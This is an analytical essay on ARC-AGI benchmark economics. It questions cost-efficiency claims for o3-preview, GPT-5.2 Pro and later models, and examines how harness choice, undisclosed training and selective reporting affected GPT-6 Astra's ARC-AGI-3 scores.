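Vahdati and colleagues nevertheless write that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. That is true of GPT-5.2 Pro if human effort costs $0.30 to $0.60. But by the same measure, the survey's own figure for Opus 4.6 is only 3 to 6 times the human cost, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview is cheaper than a person.

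The survey's energy comparison has a similar problem. It puts a person's energy use at 2,400 joules per puzzle (20 watts for two minutes) and an AI system's at a million to ten million times as much. The low end of that range is about 670 kilowatt-hours, or $67 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A model that solves puzzles for $0.17 each can't be using that much unless its developer is giving away nearly all of the electricity. At that rate, $0.17 buys at most about 2,500 times the energy a person uses.

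Ord says that when he first wrote about o3's costs, many people told him prices would soon fall. In April 2025 he pointed out that the cost estimate had instead risen tenfold. But it rose only because ARC Prize had switched to using o1-pro's price. Prices did fall rapidly, as Chollet and others had expected.

### The 390-fold claim

ARC Prize compared GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 with the roughly $4,500 it had estimated for o3-preview's high-compute run, and found a 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same comparison and called GPT-5.2's gains in "computational efficiency" stark.

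Both figures are prices, however, and the earlier one depends on which model's price ARC Prize used as a stand-in. ARC Prize adopted o3-pro's price on 10 December 2025, the same month as the GPT-5.2 Pro result. If it had kept o1-pro's price, the gain would have been about 2,900-fold. The table shows the calculation with each price, and three other calculations that start from the low-compute run.

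| Comparison | At o1's rate | At o3-pro's price | At o1-pro's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 samples (87.5%) to GPT-5.2 Pro (90.5%) | 300-fold | 390-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 6 samples (75.7%) to Gemini 3 Flash Preview (84.7%) | 120-fold | 160-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 6 samples (75.7%) to GPT-5.1 (72.8%) | 30-fold | 40-fold | 300-fold |
| 1 sample (extrapolated, 70% to 72%) to Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20-fold | 26-fold | 200-fold |

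Different price estimates for o3-preview have already caused confusion. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.1 cost about 300 times less than o3-preview's low-compute run, at nearly the same score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts" and said he had consistently underestimated how quickly such prices fall. The 300-fold figure relies on the $200 estimate from March 2025, and the gain is 40-fold on the pricing basis ARC Prize adopted weeks later.

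The 300-fold and 390-fold claims do not confirm each other, despite their similar size, because they use different price bases and start from different runs. On the same price basis, one gain is about ten times the other.

Neither claim measures computation directly. As with OpenAI's price cut for the released o3, outsiders can't tell whether a lower price reflects cheaper computation or a smaller profit margin. GPT-5.2 Pro's price may include a larger or smaller profit than o3-pro's. The problem is worse for o3-preview, because OpenAI never sold it and the $4,560 per puzzle is not a price any customer paid.

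### Whether fewer samples explain the saving

Vahdati and colleagues think the 390-fold gain comes largely from running fewer samples in parallel rather than from a fundamentally better way of reasoning. They infer this from the two o3-preview runs, where the number of samples accounted for nearly all of the difference in cost.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. The high-compute run cost about 170 times as much as the low-compute run, which in turn cost 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro:

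$$\frac{4{,}560}{11.64} \approx 392 \approx 170 \times 2.3$$

So most of the 390-fold gain comes from not paying for 1,018 extra samples. But dropping those samples alone would have lowered o3's score to 75.7%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%. The saving therefore came from an improvement in the model or its method that made the extra samples unnecessary.

The objection is more convincing as a criticism of the starting point. With 1,024 samples, o3-preview was on a very flat part of its cost curve, where a tenfold increase in cost added only 5 points. A model that scores modestly higher there at the same cost can match o3-preview's score at a tiny fraction of the cost. For $11.64, o3-preview could have run 2.6 samples, and the line through its two runs gives a score of about 74%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore about 17 points better at equal cost.

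A 17-point lead is equivalent to a smaller saving on a steeper curve. At o1's slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, it is worth a fourfold saving. Vahdati and colleagues estimate an average slope of 15 points across the systems they surveyed, which would make the saving 13-fold.

Using the low-compute run as the baseline avoids most of this problem, because that run used only 6 samples. A year later, Gemini 3 Flash Preview beat its score for about a 160th of the cost. The 9-point difference could be partly chance, but the newer model is unlikely to have actually been worse. Even a single o3-preview sample, with an estimated score of only 70% to 72%, would have cost 26 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and o3-preview's parallel sampling can't explain any of that gap.

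Needing fewer attempts can also be an advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the "refinement loop", in which a system keeps improving its program for a puzzle in response to feedback, as the main theme of that year's work. Berman refined Python code this way in 2024, then switched in 2025 to instructions in ordinary language, with up to 40 candidates per puzzle. Pang's system instead saved programs that had worked on earlier puzzles and reused them. According to Vahdati and colleagues, this cut language model calls from 36 to 10 per puzzle.

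### How fast the cost of a fixed score fell

The rate of decline depends heavily on the score one picks:

| Target score | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 55% | $0.10 (MindsAI, November 2024) | $0.12 (GPT-5 Mini, August 2025) | None | 9 months |
| 60% | $0.50 (released o3, June 2025) | $0.17 (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, December 2025) | 3-fold | 6 months |
| 75% | $27 (o3-preview, December 2024) | $0.17 (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, December 2025) | 160-fold | 12 months |
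| 87% | $4,560 (o3-preview, December 2024) | $11.64 (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | 390-fold | 12 months |
| 90% | $11.64 (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) | $0.52 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, by March 2026) | 22-fold | 3 months |

The price of scoring about 55% did not fall. The 2024 competition entries had already reached that score for 10 cents of computing time per puzzle, so GPT-5 Mini merely matched them in August 2025. The two costs aren't quite comparable, since MindsAI's leaves out profit as well as training, and its score is from the private set. But MindsAI's program only solved ARC puzzles, while GPT-5 Mini is a general-purpose model. Much of the apparent collapse in the price of reasoning on these puzzles could be general models reaching costs that specialised programs had reached earlier.

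The 60% row is the closest to an ordinary price comparison, because both costs are for models that customers could buy and the earlier model was in the steep middle of its curve. At the same pace, the cost would fall about ninefold in a year. That rate is probably too low, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored far above 60% and a weaker model might have reached 60% for less. The result also depends on the starting model. o3-pro also scored about 60% in June 2025 but cost $4.16, and measured from there the fall is 24-fold.

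Ord's general rate, fourfold a year, was much slower. It is based on Epoch AI's estimates of progress in algorithms and hardware, and doesn't account for changes in profit margins.

Costs also tend to fall fastest just after a system first reaches a score. Its developers are usually trying to show that the score is possible, and others can then look for cheaper ways to reach it. The cost of scoring 90% fell 22-fold in about three months, a pace that can't last. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% for $77 per puzzle in December 2025, and a later version scored 84.6% for under $14 by February 2026. Ord applied a long-run average to a result that was about a month old and came from an unusually wasteful configuration, so the actual fall was bound to look fast by comparison.

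Cheaper hardware can explain very little of the 390-fold price drop. At Epoch's rate, a year of hardware progress accounts for a factor of 1.4. The rest has to come from better models, better methods, lower margins or an inflated starting price.

### What the fall means for the December 2024 verdict

The low prices that followed undermine the claim that o3-preview's high-compute score was five years ahead of what people could afford. It was a little over a year ahead. The prices also show that the puzzles don't require an enormous search, even though o3-preview needed about 57 million tokens per puzzle to reach 87.5%.

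Later prices do not show that earlier models could have reached the score with a larger budget, because every cheap system in the table is newer than o3-preview. Nobody has tested o1 at $27 per puzzle, so it is still unclear whether o1 would have levelled off at 40% or reached 75%. It is also still unclear how much of o3-preview's lead came from ARC tuning.

AI Impacts' criterion uses only the rate of progress before an event, so later prices can't change that verdict either. The techniques behind o3 may have made costs fall faster afterwards, so using the later rate could hide the change that the criterion is meant to detect. If costs fall 160-fold a year, for example, the bound of 3 to 8 years for the cost discontinuity between program search and o3-preview shrinks to less than 2.

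The later scores help distinguish a single leap from a lasting speed-up. Vahdati and colleagues describe a dramatic jump in 2024 and a plateau in 2025. That pattern depends on counting o3-preview's 87.5% as the best result of 2024, since GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 3 points higher a year later. Without o3-preview, the plateau disappears. The best score on the semi-private set rises from 53.6% in December 2024 to 60.8% in June 2025, 66.7% in July and 90.5% in December. This is a gain of 37 points in a year, compared with an earlier trend of 8 points a year.

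On this reading, o3-preview was an early, expensive result from a period when progress was several times faster than before. That fits the later record better than a one-off leap, after which scores should have stayed flat until the old trend of 8 points a year caught up in about 2029. The argument isn't conclusive, because o3-preview's success probably influenced what other developers did next, and removing its score from the record doesn't remove that influence.

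Berman's later result slightly changes the comparison at a fixed budget. His 2024 entry cost either $29 or about $6 per puzzle, depending on whether the listed $2,900 includes the public set. According to the survey, his second system gained 26 points with a minimal increase in cost. The second system cost $8.42 per puzzle, which would be an increase from $6 but a large drop from $29, so the $6 figure is more likely. o3-preview's low-compute run therefore probably cost four to five times as much as Berman's 2024 entry. At 9 points per tenfold increase in cost, that difference would explain about 6 of the 22 points between them. The remaining 16 points equal about 2 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the verdict stays the same.

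### Training on similar puzzles

A falling cost per puzzle is evidence of cheaper reasoning only if the newer models aren't better prepared for this kind of puzzle. Developers can generate hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles and train on them. Much of the computation then happens once, before the test, and isn't counted in the cost per puzzle. A model that has seen most of the common rules needs less reasoning to recognise one, so its cost per puzzle falls even if it is no better at working out unfamiliar rules.

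Competition teams have done this openly. NVARC, the 2025 winner, generated puzzles by mixing concepts from existing ones and kept 103,000 that passed its checks. Its system scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues can say only that the training data for the leading commercial models is undisclosed. They suggest that leaderboard gains may come mostly from broad coverage by synthetic puzzles, but concede that one can't distinguish this from better reasoning by scores alone.

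The results on ARC-AGI-2 give some support to this suspicion. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost about a 68th as much as GPT-5.2 Pro on both benchmarks. It scored 6 points lower on ARC-AGI-1 (84.7% against 90.5%) but 21 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 (33.6% against 54.2%). On the older benchmark alone, the cheap model would seem almost as capable. Preparation for the easier puzzles could explain the smaller gap on ARC-AGI-1, but so could the fact that good models' scores converge near the top of a test.

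However, exposure to the public puzzles can't be enough on its own. They have been online since 2019, yet ARC Prize lists new models from July and October 2026 that still score poorly, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 53.5% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 22.7%. If the leading models owe their low costs to preparation, it must have been deliberate or much more thorough. The newest leading models also score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder rules. But its puzzles use the same format and kinds of concepts, so training on synthetic puzzles could raise both scores.

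o3-preview had some preparation too, from about 300 of the public training puzzles. What distorts the comparison is any additional preparation its successors received. If they received much more, the 160-fold fall overstates how much cheaper reasoning became in 2025, and Ord's slower rate may be closer to the truth for problems that nobody has trained a model to solve.

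## What a score report must show, tested on GPT-6 Astra

o3-preview's result was hard to judge largely because nobody had published information that would have settled the matter, such as o1's score at a similar cost. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doubled the record on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the puzzle benchmarks, and ARC Prize published twelve runs of the model with their costs. These runs show that a bigger budget does not explain Astra's lead. They also show that the software around a model can affect its score more than the amount of reasoning does.

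### What a reader needs

To judge whether a new score is a real advance, a reader needs to know:

- the score, with the puzzle set and the number of puzzles behind it
- the number of tokens, which stays the same when prices change
- the number of samples, and how the tester combined them into one answer
- the price per token behind any dollar figure, and the date of that price
- the harness, meaning the software that decides what the model sees, keeps and can do during the test
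- any training on the benchmark's puzzles or on imitations of them, ideally with a score for the same model without it
- the scores of earlier systems at overlapping costs

ARC Prize could not give an official price for o3-preview or say how OpenAI combined the samples, and no earlier OpenAI model had a score at a similar cost.

### Reporting after o3

ARC Prize has required cost figures since the o3 test. In June 2025 Mike Knoop wrote for ARC Prize that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science" and that every benchmark report should give cost as well as score, because developers can "buy" more accuracy.

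ARC Prize has since made its testing policy more specific. It calculates costs from public retail prices, not from what a company spends to run its model. It tests each configuration once instead of averaging several runs, declares any tools it lets a model use, and explains why it leaves out any reasoning level. It still limits each run to $10,000. An academic panel that includes Melanie Mitchell reviews the policy but not each result.

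Most researchers report much less. Vahdati and colleagues found that only 9 of the 80 ARC papers they surveyed gave both cost and performance. They recommend that papers report cost, inference time and training data. They also found that systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for systems tested on 100 or more. They attribute the difference to chance and selective choice of puzzles. Since the two groups contain different systems, some of it could also be a real difference in ability.

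### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The semi-private set contains 55 games and the public set 25.

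According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

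A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human median number of actions, when completing the level would earn 4%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

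Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions can make steady progress look sudden, as all-or-nothing scoring can on ARC-AGI-1. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, and its score rises to 100% if it learns to match them.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These are the semi-private scores under ARC Prize's common test conditions, which it now calls the Standard harness:

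| Date | Model | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | Not listed |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Not listed |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | Not listed |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not listed |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Not listed |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not listed |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 |
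| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not listed |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, high | 30.16% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The March scores are from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Test conditions changed once during this period. ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it had rewritten the standing instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It did not retest the six models already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The new instructions may have given later models an advantage over those six, but they can't explain the differences among Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Astra, which ARC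 Prize tested after the change.

### Astra's twelve runs

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. One harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
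| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

On ARC-AGI-1, o1 and o3-preview scored higher when they cost more. Astra's best result on the Standard harness was its cheapest, at $26,098, while the run without reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. With the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort.

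A likely reason is that every action costs money. A model that thinks longer before each move may need fewer moves, and the savings can exceed the cost of the extra thinking. Getting stuck is expensive because the model keeps playing until it reaches the action limit, but getting stuck early avoids the cost of the later levels. If this is right, runs with middling scores should cost the most. The Standard results fit this pattern, with the cost rising from $38,166 at the lowest score to $49,791, then falling at every step to $26,098 at the highest.

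Adjusting for cost would shrink Astra's jump only if earlier models could have come close to its score on the same budget. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for about $10,000, and Astra's best Standard run cost 2.6 times as much. Even if scores rose as steeply as o1's did on ARC-AGI-1, by 30 points per tenfold increase in cost, the larger budget would add only 12 points. ARC Prize's page on Opus 5 does not list the cost of its run. If the run stayed within the $10,000 limit, the same 12 points would raise its score from 30% to about 42%, still 20 points below Astra. Paying for more trial and error in the games would not help either, since each additional action lowers the score for the level.

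The adapter's 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than any of the Standard runs, so a bigger budget can't explain Astra's 37-point gain from changing the harness.

Each of the twelve runs cost more than ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. Together they cost about $358,500 at retail prices. The foundation had earlier decided against retesting six older models because of a cost one-ninth as large. ARC Prize's policy allows AI companies to donate credits, and the announcement does not say who paid. More runs of Opus 5 would have been useful for comparison.

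### The harness as a hidden input

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide what to write down for later turns. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published in July, this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each step and cut off the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it summarises overlong conversations, which is called compaction. The adapter keeps the earlier reasoning and uses compaction when the history grows too long.

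These features raised Astra's score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort level. With the adapter, going from no reasoning to the best setting added only 3 points. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% at that setting presumably came mostly from keeping and summarising the game's history.

Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses. Those were probably among the easier of the 480 combinations in total, counting the public games, so the saving on harder games could be quite different.

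OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 38.3% with the two features, compared with 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold increase, although OpenAI's title claims a threefold one. OpenAI ran the test itself and may have used the public games, which could explain the difference. If so, the 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Sol's 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.16%.

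François Chollet responded that testers should not use a harness built for the benchmark, but general settings available to every customer are fair. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, provided they reported the settings and costs clearly.

This is a change from April, when ARC Prize planned to publish official scores without any harness. It based that plan on an experiment with a Duke University harness that let the model run code to search its record of earlier moves. Researchers had developed the harness on a few public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that engineering for particular games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

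The Provider Adapter is different because OpenAI built its features for general use. Any test needs some kind of harness, since a program has to send the model each frame and decide how much history to include. The o3-preview test had one too, and it included OpenAI's undisclosed method of combining up to 1,024 samples.

### The comparison with Opus 5

The most widely shared comparison at Astra's launch set its 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW also published this comparison without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. TNW now recommends comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from the same harness, but the comparison leaves out Opus 5, which had raised the record to 30.16% six weeks before the launch.

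Astra's best Standard run scored 32.5 points higher than Opus 5. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own high setting, which reduces the lead to about 25 points, though the two companies' settings may not be equivalent. With 55 games and one run each, the standard error of such a lead is at most about 9 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

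Some of the lead may come from better notes. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. On the Standard harness, these notes are the main way to keep information over a long game, so a model that writes better notes can score higher without being better at discovering rules. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers the need for good notes fair because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

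The Standard harness may also have suited Claude models better than OpenAI's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If the same was true of Astra's Standard runs, its measured lead over Opus 5 is too small.

It is much less clear how the models compare when both have good memory features. According to TNW, Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If that is right, the adapter's 99.9% doesn't set Astra apart from the older model. But TNW does not say which games Nvidia used or whether it designed the harness for them, and the Duke experiment shows how much designing a harness for particular games can matter. A fair comparison would test Opus 5 on the semi-private games with Anthropic's own general-purpose memory features.

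### Counting actions instead of dollars

ARC-AGI-3's score includes efficiency, measured in actions rather than money. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, it measures how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. Counting actions avoids much of the trouble with o3-preview's cost, because the count doesn't depend on prices and can't change after the test. It also puts people and models on the same scale.

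However, the action count leaves out computation. A model can generate a million tokens before each move and receive the same score as one that moves immediately. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it run its own code. Astra wrote programs to search for routes through a maze and predict the movements of patrols, and none of this would count as actions either. Action counts are therefore useful alongside cost figures but can't replace them.

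At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The human participants earned $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer actions, so a player who tried to save actions could probably have beaten the baseline too.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people. The squared score is therefore less of a distortion than it might have been, because most of the difference between models comes from how many levels they finish.

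Astra still cost roughly 19 to 27 times as much as a person. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas participants received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize suggests that energy is the closer comparison, and calculates that a participant's brain uses only 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. But Astra's $342 is a retail price, which also has to cover hardware, staff and any profit, so comparing energy use would require a figure for the electricity Astra used.

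### Gaps in the Astra report

| What a reader needs | What ARC Prize's announcement and policy give for Astra |
|---|---|
| Score and puzzle set | Yes, for the 55 semi-private games |
| Tokens | Only the saving from the adapter, on games solved with both harnesses |
| Samples | One run per setting |
| Price basis and date | Retail prices, September 2026 |
| Harness | Both described, with public testing code |
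| Training on the benchmark | No statement |
| Earlier systems at overlapping costs | None |

The missing token counts make the costs hard to interpret. TNW gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, $26,098 could buy 2.6 billion input tokens or about 520 million output tokens, and the announcement does not say how the cost was split between the two.

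Undisclosed training is a more serious gap. *ARC-AGI-3* counts training on imitations of its games as overfitting, and the foundation believes something like this has already happened with its older benchmarks, deliberately or not. During a test of Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. No similar evidence has emerged for Astra, but outsiders can't rule out similar training.

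ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private puzzles. This is difficult for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The April paper describes the public games as easier, but in a November 2026 version of its testing policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

OpenAI's own reporting also drew criticism. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. The model's ARC-AGI-3 score had also risen from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high, so OpenAI probably switched to the better run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a developer repeats tests under different conditions until the score improves.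 Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and proposed requiring companies to explain any revision.

Choosing the best run made little difference here, because all six adapter runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The runs used the same games, so they partly replicate one another. The choice of harness matters far more, and reports have started to reflect that. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) put both scores in its headline.

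### Was Astra a step change?

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", almost the same words Chollet used for o3. Astra's gain of 32.5 points on the Standard harness was the largest so far. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had also raised the record sharply in the preceding weeks, and percentage points understate gains near zero. The odds of success rose by a factor of 5.6 from Opus 4.8 to Sol, 5.1 from Sol to Opus 5, and 3.9 from Opus 5 to Astra. Three such steps within about three months look more like a very fast climb than a single jump. By AI Impacts' criterion, Astra was only about three months ahead of the trend from the March launch to Opus 5.

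The phrase is also too broad if it refers to capabilities in general. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the same as its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the ranking may have changed. Astra's gains outside ARC-AGI-3 were uneven. For example, its rate of invented answers on a knowledge test was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, but it did worse than its predecessor on some tests, including one of scientific programming.
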